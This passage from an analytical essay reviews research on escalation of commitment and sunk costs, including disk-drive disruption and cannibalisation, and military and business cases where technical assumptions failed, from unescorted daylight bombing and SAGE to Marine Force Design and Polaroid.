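Staw's result has proved hard to reproduce. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition that had produced the most escalation in his study, in which subjects were responsible for an earlier decision that had turned out badly. They found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, their 96 subjects put an average of 46% of the new money into the failing division, compared with 64.8% for Staw's subjects.

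Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials and changed the decision from research spending to advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 subjects, people reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad results and, averaging the published figures in the same way, about 55.2% after good ones. In five of the seven, the difference was in the opposite direction from Staw's prediction. The researchers had suspected that people might be patient with research because it pays off slowly, so they also varied whether the figures covered five years or five quarters, but this made no reliable difference.

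In Poland, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used a translation of Staw's scenario and analysed 365 people. They found no sign that responsibility mattered, either alone or in combination with bad news. People gave somewhat more money to the division that was doing well. The paper describes this result as consistent with Staw, but Staw's responsible students gave more to the division that was doing badly. Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw asked responsible subjects to explain their first choice in writing, which could well strengthen commitment to that choice. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and found no escalation either.

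Other results are more favourable. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, reports that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, although neither was necessary for it. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, retested the idea with standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reported partial support for Staw.

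The evidence on sunk costs is stronger than the evidence on responsibility. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combines 20 experiments and reports a large effect, which was larger when the imaginary project involved information technology. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, avoided some of the weaknesses of imaginary projects. Their subjects worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. About 23% kept the worse ticket, and the researchers attribute roughly a third of this to people's tendency to overvalue what they own. That error rate is serious, but much lower than the 85% who wanted to finish the aircraft.

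*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined more than 35 years of research to compare the many proposed causes of escalation and the theories behind them. Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance in any one of them, but it does not correct for scenarios that leave out information needed for a good decision. If journals preferred to publish positive results, the pooled estimates will be too high.

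Proposed remedies for escalation have held up no better than the original finding. *Deescalation strategies* tested one of them, holding managers accountable for how they decide rather than for how things turn out. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the experiment with materials as close to the original as they could make them and did not get the same results. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested two recommended remedies in a working organisation and found conditional support for them. Armstrong and colleagues note that these employees showed no escalation bias in the first place, possibly because they were making a familiar kind of decision about selling expenses.

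That last result is a reason for caution about experiments that give students scenarios. A student reading about an aircraft has no engineers to consult and no plan recording why it was worth building. The question also allows only two of the four outcomes, finishing the aircraft or stopping. The company cannot sell the radar-proof coating to the rival or use the design for something else. Staw's students could at least move money to another division, which keeps the aim and replaces the means. The experiments therefore establish that past spending can bias a decision, but they are a poor guide to how often an organisation with all its options will persist.

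### Evidence from real organisations

Basketball teams offer an unusual chance to look for the same bias in real decisions. In the American professional league, teams take turns picking new players, so an early pick is a large investment. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that early picks got more time on court and stayed longer in the league than later picks who had performed equally well. Coaches may have been right to expect more of the early picks, so Camerer and Weber (1999) re-examined the data with better controls for such expectations. They found a smaller effect, but it was still present. The decision-makers were professionals with a great deal to lose, and performance statistics were available to everyone.

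*The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) used company records and a laboratory task to study persistence in strategy. The records covered American airlines and trucking companies over about ten years, during which the government deregulated both industries. Before deregulation, officials controlled prices and routes, so a company could do well without competing much on either. Afterwards, the companies that had been most successful under the old rules were the most likely to keep their strategies, and their performance suffered as a result.

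The researchers could not tell why from records alone, so they had students manage a company in a business simulation whose conditions changed sharply partway through. Again, those who had done well before the change changed their strategies less and did worse afterward. They were more satisfied with their past performance and more confident that their strategy was correct. They also set higher goals and were less inclined to seek information from critics.

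Staw's students stuck with a decision because it was failing and they were to blame, whereas these managers kept a strategy because it had worked. The second problem may be harder to notice, since nobody feels a need to make excuses. It fits Dewar's observation that success turns assumptions into office routine. But deregulation is a political change, announced publicly on a known date. A company whose technology is slowly becoming obsolete gets a much vaguer warning, so past success might do even more harm there, though the study does not test that.

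### Whether a change destroys existing skills

Tushman and Anderson (1986), in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments*, asked when a technical change favours newcomers. They traced the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980, looking for sudden jumps in measures of performance, such as the capacity of the largest cement kiln or the seat-miles the best airliner could fly in a year. They then separated competence-enhancing changes, which build on what firms in the industry already know, from competence-destroying ones.

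Jet aircraft were competence-enhancing for airlines, which still needed to know how to schedule flights, maintain aircraft and fill seats. The rotary cement kiln, which spread from the 1890s, was competence-destroying, because experience with the older vertical kilns was little help in running it. Existing firms introduced most of the competence-enhancing changes, and new firms introduced most of the competence-destroying ones. Tushman and Anderson also found that competence-destroying changes made the industry less predictable, and that firms which adopted major changes early grew faster than the rest.

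The pattern makes sense, but it rests on only a handful of jumps in three industries, regardless of how many firms those industries contained. The researchers also classified the changes after the event. They judged them by the skills involved, but knowing that the old firms had lost may have inclined them to conclude that a change had destroyed old skills. The classification can help a company assess its own position only if it can be made beforehand.

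Firms can also lose their technical advantage and keep their customers. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, through several changes that undermined their engineering knowledge. The established firms' new machines were often worse than those of newcomers, but many of the firms survived, partly because they owned libraries of typefaces that printers still wanted and newcomers could not easily copy.

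### Disk drives and disruption

Clayton Christensen, a management scholar at Harvard, made a different distinction, between sustaining and disruptive innovations. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways that a firm's existing customers value, however hard it is to develop. A disruptive innovation is at first worse by those customers' standards, but it is smaller, simpler or cheaper and suits other customers. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen used a trade publication's records of every disk-drive model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994. A disk drive stores a computer's data on spinning magnetic discs, and over those years the standard diameter shrank from 14 inches to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and below.

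The first 8-inch drives held far too little data for mainframe computers, the main market for 14-inch drives. Makers of minicomputers, which were smaller machines, bought them instead. The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew faster than mainframe users' needs, until they were good enough for mainframes too. By then the new companies making 8-inch drives had years of experience with them. Two-thirds of the established 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest were about two years late. All the established manufacturers eventually left the industry.

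Christensen later counted 116 new technologies in the disk drive industry. The established leaders stayed ahead in the 111 sustaining technologies, including some that were technically very demanding, but lost their position in the other five, which were smaller drives built mostly from familiar components. If this is right, firms usually fail because they listen to good customers and invest where profits are highest, which most managers would call sound practice, and rarely because the engineering is too hard for them. The technical assumption that proves wrong is that the inferior product will remain inferior for their most important customers.

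A result with no exceptions in either direction is grounds for suspicion, especially with only five cases. It also depends on whether "losing" means losing the lead in one generation of products or failing as a business. The historian Jill Lepore objected in *The Disruption Machine* (2014) that Christensen counted some firms as casualties although they went on to prosper. Seagate, for example, was late with 3.5-inch drives but was the largest company in the industry in the year his book appeared.

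King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, checked the theory on a larger scale. They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples in two books, and asked 79 experts on the industries concerned whether four parts of the theory were true of them:

- established firms were improving their products for existing customers;
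- those improvements had gone beyond what customers needed;
- the firms were capable of responding to the newcomer but failed to do so;
- they got into serious trouble as a result.

All four held in only seven cases (9%). Some established firms had no realistic way to respond, and others had old costs, such as pensions, that newcomers did not.

Requiring all four parts at once is a strict test. If each held in 55% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold together in about 9%. The result is therefore compatible with each part being right about half the time, which would make the theory a useful list of things to check but a bad basis for prediction. The experts also knew how each case had ended. But the theory's own advocates chose these examples, so it would probably fit a random sample of industries less well. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald replied to critics in general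 in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), arguing that people apply the term far too loosely. That may be true of the public, but it doesn't easily explain the poor fit of cases from Christensen's own books.

### Competing with one's own products

Economists have another explanation for the delay, which requires neither bias nor excessive attention to customers. An established firm's new product takes sales from its old one, which is called cannibalisation, whereas a newcomer has no old sales to lose. Suppose an established firm would earn £100 million from its old drive if nobody launched a smaller one. A smaller drive would earn £90 million and cost £50 million to develop, but it would cut the old drive's earnings to £40 million. The firm's total earnings would rise by only £30 million, less than the development cost, so it doesn't launch the smaller drive. A newcomer would gain the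 whole £90 million for the same cost, so it does.

The calculation changes if the established firm expects the newcomer to enter the market. If the newcomer launches first, the old drive will earn only £40 million anyway. If the established firm could keep the newcomer out by launching first, it would end up with £80 million after paying for development, so it should launch at once. Established firms are delayed by fear of cannibalising their own sales and hurried by fear of being overtaken, and theory alone can't establish which fear is stronger.

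Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard disk drives, using industry data from 1981 to 1998. He built a model in which each firm decides when to enter, adopt the new drive or leave, given what it expects its rivals to do, and estimated the costs and profits that best explained the firms' decisions. The model let him simulate the industry with one motive removed. Cannibalisation, the loss of a firm's existing sales to its own new product, accounted for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers, even though established firms had a strong incentive to get in first and could adopt the new drive more cheaply.

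The cost result agrees with Christensen that lack of ability was not the main problem. The other results give less support to the idea that these firms made a mistake, since on Igami's account much of their delay was profitable. However, his model assumes that firms look ahead and choose what is best for them, so a manager who delayed out of stubbornness would be counted as having a good commercial reason. The 57% is therefore an estimate of how much of the delay self-interest could explain if the firms were rational, and it cannot be evidence against escalation of commitment.

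The disk-drive records show when a company began selling a smaller drive but not the strategy behind it, so they cannot settle the matter. A firm that deliberately waited for a signpost and a firm that was not paying attention could both have the same two-year delay. Telling them apart requires minutes, memoranda and drafts of plans, which survive for relatively few organisations.

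## Military histories: bombers, air defence, missiles and amphibious war

Armed forces write down many of their reasons for decisions, and governments eventually release some of the papers. This lets historians follow arguments inside a headquarters that they could not find in sales records. The cases below begin with a bombing doctrine that failed in combat and end with changes to the US Marine Corps and Army that nobody can yet judge.

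### Unescorted daylight bombing

In the 1930s, instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School taught that bombers could cripple an enemy by hitting selected factories, power stations and railways in daylight, when crews could see to aim. They thought the bombers would not need fighter escorts, partly because of their speed, according to HistoryNet. When the four-engined B-17 first flew in the mid-1930s, it was faster than most fighters, so the instructors expected that enemy pilots would seldom catch it. If they did, the bombers would stay in tight formation and drive them off with their own guns. The doctrine therefore depended on the assumption that a formation of bombers could defend itself all the way to a distant target and back.

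By 1943 German fighters could easily catch a B-17, and some fired rockets from about 1,000 yards. The Americans lost 22 of the 60 bombers that reached Kiel in a raid that June, according to *Pointblank*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. On 14 October the Eighth Air Force sent 291 B-17s from England to bomb the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. The escorting fighters had to turn back near Aachen, about 240 miles from the British coast, and the Germans then attacked the bombers all the way to the target and back to the Channel. Sixty B-17s did not return. The Eighth had lost 148 bombers on four raids in six days, about 11% of those it sent. At that rate, a crew had about a 30% chance of surviving ten raids.

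The Americans had already tried to make the bombers better at defending themselves. They improved the formations, added guns at the front and sent along a few YB-40s, which were B-17s converted into heavily armed escorts, though the official history calls their value dubious. They also had poor information about how the fighting was going. Bomber crews claimed to have destroyed 186 German fighters on the October Schweinfurt raid, while German records show 38 lost in combat. The claims implied that the Americans were shooting down three aircraft for each one they lost, when they were actually losing more than they shot down. The number of bombers that failed to return was a much better measure of how the fighting was going.

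The remedy was a fighter that carried enough fuel to stay with the bombers. Engineers fitted fighters with drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a pilot releases before a fight. But Eslinger (1997) notes in *The Neglect of Long-Range Escort Development During the Interwar Years (1918–1943)* that an early German attack could force the escorts to release their tanks, leaving them without the fuel to continue. Until February 1944, the P-47 could not escort bombers in force much beyond 300 miles. The P-38 could go 520 miles with two drop tanks. The P-51 Mustang became available for combat in December 1943, and by March 1944 it had tanks that let it fly as far as the bombers were likely to go.

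Historians disagree about why the Army entered the war without such a fighter. Eslinger blames money more than doctrine. A 1923 expansion plan would have cost about $90 million a year, more than a third of the Army's budget, and the Air Corps had to choose which aircraft to develop. But he also reports that research funds were roughly constant from the mid-1920s to the mid-1930s, and that Army engineers were working on drop tanks by the end of the 1920s. A drop tank costs far less than a new aircraft. Tight budgets forced the Air Corps to give something up, but it probably gave up escorts because it believed bombers could defend themselves.

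Historians also disagree about what Schweinfurt changed. Reichert, in *Schweinfurt*, credits the October raid with finally convincing policymakers that they urgently needed long-range fighters. Truxal (2023), in *Disaster Over Schweinfurt*, argues that the changes were already under way, and the dates support him. The Army Air Forces had ordered extra fuel tanks for the Mustang in June, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *‘Black Thursday’*. On 27 September, P-47s with drop tanks accompanied bombers to Emden and back, the first time American fighters had escorted a raid all the way to a German target. A group of P-38s that should have flown ahead of the bombers to Schweinfurt became operational one day too late. The raid did make the Eighth less willing to continue without escorts. It made no more deep attacks into Germany in clear weather that year, at first by choice and from December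 because of the weather.

By October, the commander of the Eighth, Lieutenant General Ira Eaker, no longer believed in unescorted bombing. He had been asking for long-range fighters, but his superior, General Henry Arnold, wrote angrily on 26 September to ask why he was not sending more than 500 aircraft against a target, and winter weather was approaching. According to Truxal, Eaker kept using a method he knew was failing because he had no time to wait for a better one. To the Germans, this would have looked the same as faith in the old doctrine.

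Pfeffer argues that belief in the doctrine was reasonable until the autumn of 1943, given what planners could have known. That is fair to the instructors of the mid-1930s, who had a bomber faster than most fighters. The argument is harder to accept for the summer of 1943, after the raid on Kiel, and Eslinger thinks the need for escorts was already clear from the Spanish Civil War.

The Eighth Air Force's bombers still attacked chosen targets by day, but fighters now escorted them. Lesher's *The Evolution of Long-Range Escort Doctrine in World War II* treats this as a change of doctrine. Officers made the change, as Rosen's theory would predict, although it took months rather than a generation. The purpose of the bombing also shifted. In 1943 the bombers mostly attacked the German air force, to prepare for the invasion of France, and they began systematically bombing Germany's vital industries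 only after the Allies were ashore. An instructor who had expected bombing to decide the war by itself might have said that the Eighth Air Force had abandoned his aim as well.

### War Plan Orange

American naval officers developed a plan for war with Japan, code-named Orange, from 1907 to 1941 (Train 1993). They expected Japan to seize American possessions in the western Pacific, the US fleet to fight its way back across the ocean, and a blockade to then force Japan to give in. They argued for years about the middle phase. Bookmate's *War Plan Orange*, a summary of Edward Miller's history of the plan, describes a "thrusting" school of strategists and a "cautionary" one.

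Early versions of the plan assumed that battleships would settle the war in one great battle between the two fleets. Aircraft undermined that assumption over about 20 years, and planners fitted them into the existing scheme, seeking Pacific islands as airfields as well as anchorages. The Navy also experimented with airships that could launch aeroplanes, but several crashed with heavy loss of life, and Task & Purpose reports that the Navy decided aircraft carriers were the better choice. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft put much of the American battleship fleet out of action at Pearl Harbor, but the carriers were elsewhere. The great battle between battleships never happened. The Americans still crossed the Pacific from island to island and blockaded Japan, pursuing the plan's original aim after replacing much of the means.

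The planners had committed themselves to an advance across the Pacific that ended in a blockade. That strategy was specific enough that they could have abandoned it, for example by relying on armies in China, whereas a looser aim such as "defeat Japan" was almost certain to survive once Japan attacked.

The plan's political assumptions held up less well than its technical ones. According to Task & Purpose, Doyle (1980) observed in *The U.S. Navy and War Plan Orange, 1933-1940* that the plan assumed Germany was still the defeated country it had been after the First World War. By early 1941 Germany controlled much of Europe, and American and British staff officers agreed that they would have to defeat it before Japan. *The Air Corps Prepares for War, 1939-41* describes how *RAINBOW 5*, the American war plan that followed that spring, called for an offensive in Europe and a strategic defence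 against Japan. This political change altered the timing and scale of the Pacific war without making any ship or aircraft obsolete.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later claimed that only Japan's suicide pilots had surprised the planners. The National Interest's *Does WWII Provide a Blueprint for America to Fight WWIII Against China?* says there is some truth in this but compares the actual planning to grinding sausage, with officers repeatedly fighting over drafts and revising them. After a victory, it is easy to remember only the drafts that proved right. The quarrels may have helped, because a navy with two schools of thought has an alternative ready when one proves wrong.

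### SAGE

In September 1949 an American weather aircraft landed in Alaska with radioactive debris on its filter papers. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the level was too high for anything but an atomic explosion, which meant the Soviet Union had the bomb. The US Air Force had to stop Soviet bombers before they reached American cities, but its existing defences were poor at catching fast aircraft or detecting low-flying ones. Work began in 1951 on a new system, which became SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Radars across the continent sent their readings to large computers, which combined them into a picture of the sky. Operators pointed a light gun at objects on a screen to identify them, and the system helped direct fighters and other weapons towards the bombers.

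SAGE was enormous. Each command centre used more than 49,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 250 tons and consumed three megawatts of power, according to the Computer History Museum's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), which puts the total cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, gives an estimate of $10 billion. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* counts 24 direction centres and three combat centres and says the project cost more than the one that built the first atomic bombs. (Other counts of the sites are slightly lower.)

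The SAGE air-defence system was designed on the assumption that a nuclear attack would come by aircraft. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and no fighter could intercept one. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains that the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles by the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963. The Air Force still kept both its aim and its means, finishing the system and running it into the early 1980s.

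Keeping SAGE after the Soviet Union had missiles may have made some sense. Scrapping it would have let Soviet bombers attack almost unopposed, which might have persuaded the Soviet Union to build more of them. But missiles made SAGE less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 100 bombers and SAGE could stop 60 of them. If the Soviet Union then added 100 missiles, SAGE would still stop 60 bombers, but that would be only 30% of the attack rather than 60%, and the 140 bombers and missiles that got through might leave little for SAGE to protect. Missiles could also destroy SAGE's command centres before the bombers arrived.

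Whether the Air Force should have stopped in 1957 depends on how much it still had to spend on SAGE and what else that money could have bought, not on the total cost, some of which was already sunk. Rozee says that SAGE never worked, because the Soviet Union could easily have jammed its radars. That weakness would have been as serious in 1955 as in 1963, so missiles did not cause it. The system was never tested against a real attack, because no bombers came. The Air Force's need for SAGE had also led to the founding of Lincoln Laboratory, which outlived the system.

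### Sentinel and Safeguard

The United States also tried to defend itself against missiles. In the 1960s the Army developed Nike-X, a set of radars, computers and interceptors for shooting down incoming warheads. A large radar would detect missiles 1,500 to 2,000 miles away, and a second would guide two kinds of interceptor, the long-range Spartan, with a four-megaton nuclear warhead, and the short-range Sprint, with a much smaller one. These figures come from *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* (1969), published in Foreign Relations of the United States.

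The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior American officers, wanted to use the Nike-X missile defence to protect 25 cities against a limited Soviet attack and to give the whole country a thinner defence. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, doubted that any such system could keep up, because the Soviet Union could respond by building more warheads, but the Joint Chiefs and members of Congress pressed for one. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists purposes for a missile defence that include protecting cities from China, protecting American Minuteman missiles from the Soviet Union, guarding against an accidental launch and discouraging nuclear blackmail.

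In September 1967 the government chose China as the main reason for the system, which it named Sentinel. Time's *The ABM* recalls that McNamara admitted the grounds were "marginal," and a joke at the time was that Sentinel was really a defence against Republicans.

President Richard Nixon inherited the Sentinel missile defence programme. On 5 March 1969 his deputy defence secretary, David Packard, told the National Security Council that there was no simple rationale for going ahead. Nine days later Nixon announced a revised system, soon named Safeguard. The Department of Defense lists his three objectives as protecting American land-based missiles against a Soviet attack, defending against China and defending against accidental launches, in that order. Packard (1970) says the department first called the plan "modified Sentinel," which is a fair description of the hardware.

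The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, argues that the missions of Sentinel and Safeguard were essentially the same, and this is largely right. Sentinel's designers had already planned to add a defence of Minuteman later, according to *Sentinel System*, and the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973) describes that defence as an option from the start. Nixon kept the means and made one of the existing justifications the main one. But the change in priority mattered, because a defence of missile bases belongs in the countryside and can succeed even if some warheads get through, whereas a single warhead can destroy a city.

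Packard's own memo suggests that someone starting afresh would have chosen different equipment to protect missile bases. To defend Minuteman more strongly, he proposed developing an improved Sprint and a smaller, cheaper radar and computer, which the Army could deploy in larger numbers from 1977. Development would cost about $750 million. Sentinel's designers had to use Nike-X equipment. The government had a real reason to protect its missiles, but it was using hardware developed for a different problem.

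It is also doubtful that a technical failure caused the change of 1969. The interceptors and radars worked no better or worse than they had in 1967, and people living near the planned sites objected to having nuclear weapons beside their cities. Nixon had wanted 12 Safeguard sites, but when the Army declared the system fully operational in September 1975, it had only one, in North Dakota. Congress voted that autumn to close the site. The programme would therefore count as a new justification in 1969 and as the end of both aim and means in 1975.

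### The British defence white paper of 1957

Britain's defence minister, Duncan Sandys, gave up on an old technology too early, the opposite mistake to that of the American bomber generals. He took office in January 1957 with instructions to make large cuts in spending and manpower. In April he published a white paper, or statement of government policy, that ended compulsory military service and committed Britain to nuclear deterrence. Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through* recounts that the government also cancelled many advanced fighters then in development and planned to abolish Fighter Command.

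The technical assumption was that missiles would soon replace manned aircraft. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1957* describes this as a belief that the days of manned aircraft were drawing to a close. Sandys had chaired the wartime committee on German flying bombs and rockets, which may have made missiles seem less remote to him than to most politicians. His paper also drew on a working party that had studied future threats to Britain. The main ones, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society, were medium-range nuclear missiles, very fast high-flying bombers, slower low-flying bombers and uncrewed supersonic aircraft. Two of the four were bombers, so even the forecast gave some reason to keep developing fighters.

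In November 1957, after the first Soviet intercontinental missile tests, the Labour MP Emrys Hughes asked Sandys whether events had made the white paper obsolete. Sandys answered that they had "strikingly confirmed" it, according to Hansard (1957), the record of Parliament. The tests confirmed only the half that few people doubted, which was that missiles would matter a great deal. They provided little evidence that missiles could replace older technology in tasks such as identifying an unknown aircraft over the North Sea or supporting soldiers in a distant colony.

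Fighter Command won a reprieve, and one of the spared aircraft, the English Electric P.1, became the Lightning, which served until 1988. The Royal Air Force still flies crewed fighters. Sandys had favoured Blue Streak, Britain's planned nuclear missile, but in February 1960 The Spectator's *Defence* (1960) called it obsolete before it had entered service, and the government cancelled it as a weapon two months later. Critics feared that an enemy could destroy it on the ground before its crew could launch it. Britain kept its bombers in the meantime and then bought submarine-launched missiles from the United States.

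Sandys had kept the aim of defending Britain and replaced the means, and his successors replaced them again. It is hard to say how much of this was a technical misjudgement, because a minister under orders to save money has a strong incentive to believe a forecast that makes expensive aircraft unnecessary. He might have cancelled many of the same fighters if the working party had reported the opposite, and presented the decision differently. Historians have found other weaknesses in the White Paper besides its forecast. *Home Defence and the Sandys Defence White Paper, 1957* argues that the White Paper stressed how destructive hydrogen bombs were but failed to justify cutting civil defence, which encouraged the government's critics.

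### Marine Corps Force Design

The US Marine Corps is now making a comparable bet. For decades it organised itself to land large forces on defended beaches and fight inland. In a passage quoted by 19FortyFive, General David Berger, who became commandant in July 2019, wrote that this design had not changed in its essentials since the 1950s and was no longer what the country needed. The design's technical assumption was that large ships could come close enough to a hostile shore to land an army. Long-range precision missiles, which China has in large numbers, have made that much more doubtful.

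Berger's plan, Force Design 2030, began in 2020. It prepares smaller, dispersed units to operate from islands and coasts within range of Chinese weapons, where they would find enemy ships and help sink them. To pay for it, the Marine Corps gave up hundreds of tanks and cut towed artillery and helicopter units. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Marine Corps Force Design Initiative* reports a planned reduction of 12,000 personnel by 2030.

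About 30 retired generals opposed the plan, as AviationPros' *Marines Unveil Force Structure Update Amid Opposition From Retired Generals* reported. They feared the Corps would lose its ability to respond to crises worldwide and to combine tanks, artillery and aircraft in battle, and they called the new methods unproven. A comment published by Marine Corps Compass Points, a newsletter that carries the critics' views, accuses Berger of bypassing the Corps's normal process for testing such ideas and relying on a small group of retired Marines.

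Supporters answer that the critics have had a full hearing. *Marine Force Design Changes Overdue Despite Critics' Claims* (2023) says that Congress rejected their arguments after more than 400 meetings and briefings, and War on the Rocks adds that three presidential administrations have found no merit in those arguments. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design Update October 2025* (2025) still calls the plan the service's strategic priority.

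Political approval shows that the plan has survived, but not that it would work. Small units on islands would need food, fuel and missiles, and an enemy that can hit a large ship can probably hit a supply boat. But the critics' preferred force is also unproven against modern missiles. American troops have not made a large landing against a defended shore since Inchon in 1950. Neither side can cite a battle as evidence, so both rely on war games, exercises and judgement.

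The two sides also disagree about what the original aim was. If it was to help the Navy control coasts and narrow seas, Berger kept the aim and replaced the means. If it was to seize beaches and respond to any crisis, he partly dropped the aim, which is roughly the generals' complaint. The Corps claims continuity. *Statement of General Eric M. Smith, Commandant of the Marine Corps*, presented to Congress in 2026, describes a combined-arms force that conducts amphibious operations and denies the sea to an enemy. Almost anyone in the dispute could accept that wording, so it is weak evidence that the old aim has survived.

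### The US Army and drones

The US Army, for which RAND first devised assumption-based planning, has been cancelling equipment partly because of the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones have found and destroyed vehicles that cost hundreds of times as much. In February 2024 it cancelled a new scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, said the war had shown how much aerial reconnaissance had changed. The Army had assumed that a crewed helicopter could get close enough to the enemy to observe it and return safely.

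Much larger cuts followed in 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to drop outdated weapons, and its leaders planned to stop buying two kinds of light vehicle, including the Humvee, as well as the AH-64D Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Army Scrap ‘Outdated’ Systems, Cuts Include JLTVs, AH-64Ds, Gray Eagles*. Defense Daily's *Army’s ‘Invest To Divest’ Strategy For Transformation Plan Includes $4.9 Billion* reported that the Army proposed $4.9 billion of cuts and $8.9 billion of spending on its new plans for the 2026 budget year. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Congress that the Army needed less expensive weapons, citing Ukraine's cheap drone attacks on Russian bombers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders propose bolstering lethality through transformation*.

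Drones do not explain every cancellation on the list. The Army also cancelled the M10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a large gun, just over a year after the first deliveries. Shephard's *Axe swings on US Army procurements* says it was too heavy, and Fox News reported that Driscoll later used it as an example of bad purchasing. Both problems would have been clear without drones. Defense Daily reported that the Army had also cancelled a new surveillance drone and a robotic combat vehicle. Those decisions are hard to attribute to the rise of unmanned warfare, since both systems were themselves unmanned. A government that wants to save money or settle old complaints may use a new technology as a convenient justification, as Sandys perhaps did in 1957.

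A spokesman for General Atomics, which builds the cancelled Gray Eagle drone and has its own reasons to defend it, objected to the word "obsolete". He told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company had developed a modernised version and that the Army would still need aerial surveillance. He is right that the need remains, but whether a large drone can still meet it depends on the enemy's air defences. A drone that is easy to shoot down over Ukraine might survive where those defences are weak.

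Several of the decisions were also less final than they sounded. Army officials told GAO, Congress's auditing agency, that none of the proposed aviation changes were settled and that they depended on the 2026 budget. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Back Army’s M-10 Booker Cancellation, Rebuke Other Proposed Cuts* reported that a House committee accepted the end of the M10 but funded several other programmes that the Army wanted to stop. The Congressional Research Service notes that the changes could affect bases and manufacturers in members' districts, which gives Congress a reason unrelated to drones to resist them.

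By 2026 the Army also seemed to be reconsidering. AviationPros' *Hegseth Rethinking Army Reforms, Cuts to Aviation* (2026) quotes Driscoll saying that the Humvee could still help at the border and after natural disasters, even if it was no longer right for everything. If the Army keeps the vehicle mainly for those jobs, it will have kept the means but replaced the justification. For surveillance, it is trying to achieve the same aim by new means. The reform is therefore producing at least two of the four outcomes, and it is too early to classify it as a whole.

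### The choice of cases

These seven cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs. They appear here partly because they are well known, left good records and illustrate different outcomes. The American planners who wrote War Plan Orange also wrote War Plan Red, for a war against the British Empire, but few people now study whether Red's technical assumptions held up, because that war never came. A count that included such forgotten plans might give very different results. All seven cases also come from the United States and Britain, two rich countries that had time to correct mistakes and did not have to defend a land border against a stronger neighbour.

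These cases are also weak evidence about which responses were wise. The bombing doctrine and War Plan Orange were used in war against the enemies they were designed for, while SAGE, Safeguard and Force Design never have been. The cases can't show the effect of a technical failure on its own, because budgets, elections and rivalries changed at about the same time in most of them.

The National Interest's *Your History Book Is Wrong* explains that French planners expected a German attack through Belgium and used the Maginot Line's forts to free their best troops to meet it there. The popular account, in which France trusted the forts and forgot that the Germans could go round them, is therefore misleading. The planners did overlook a fast advance through the Ardennes, according to History Hit's *3 Graphics That Explain the Maginot Line*.

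## Business histories: Polaroid, Intel, Kodak, Fujifilm and electric cars

An army may wait decades to learn whether its plans would work, but a company gets sales and profit figures every month. These should make it easier to notice when a technical assumption has failed, but they mostly cover products the company already sells, and an old product can stay very profitable until shortly before customers abandon it. Polaroid and Kodak had this problem with photographic film. Intel's memory chips became unprofitable while it had something better to sell, and Ford lost money by moving to electric cars faster than its customers did.

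### Polaroid

Polaroid sold instant cameras, which produced a print on the spot, and the special film they used. Its sales grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Davies. Kodak started selling instant cameras in 1976, but Polaroid forced it out of the market by 1985 and later collected $925 million in damages.

Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied how Polaroid responded to digital imaging and argued that its managers' beliefs shaped which skills the company built. Gavetti later described two of these beliefs in the Tuck School of Business's *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. Polaroid's leaders thought that technical breakthroughs created their own markets, and that all the money in photography came from consumables such as film, so they sold cameras at or below cost and made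 their profit on film.

Polaroid's faith in research led it into digital imaging early. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by Davies's figures, digital work took more than 40% of its research spending by 1989. The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* quotes an internal report forecasting that amateur photographers would process pictures electronically, view them on a television and print them only if they wanted to. Polaroid had good reason to worry about optional printing, because it made its money from prints.

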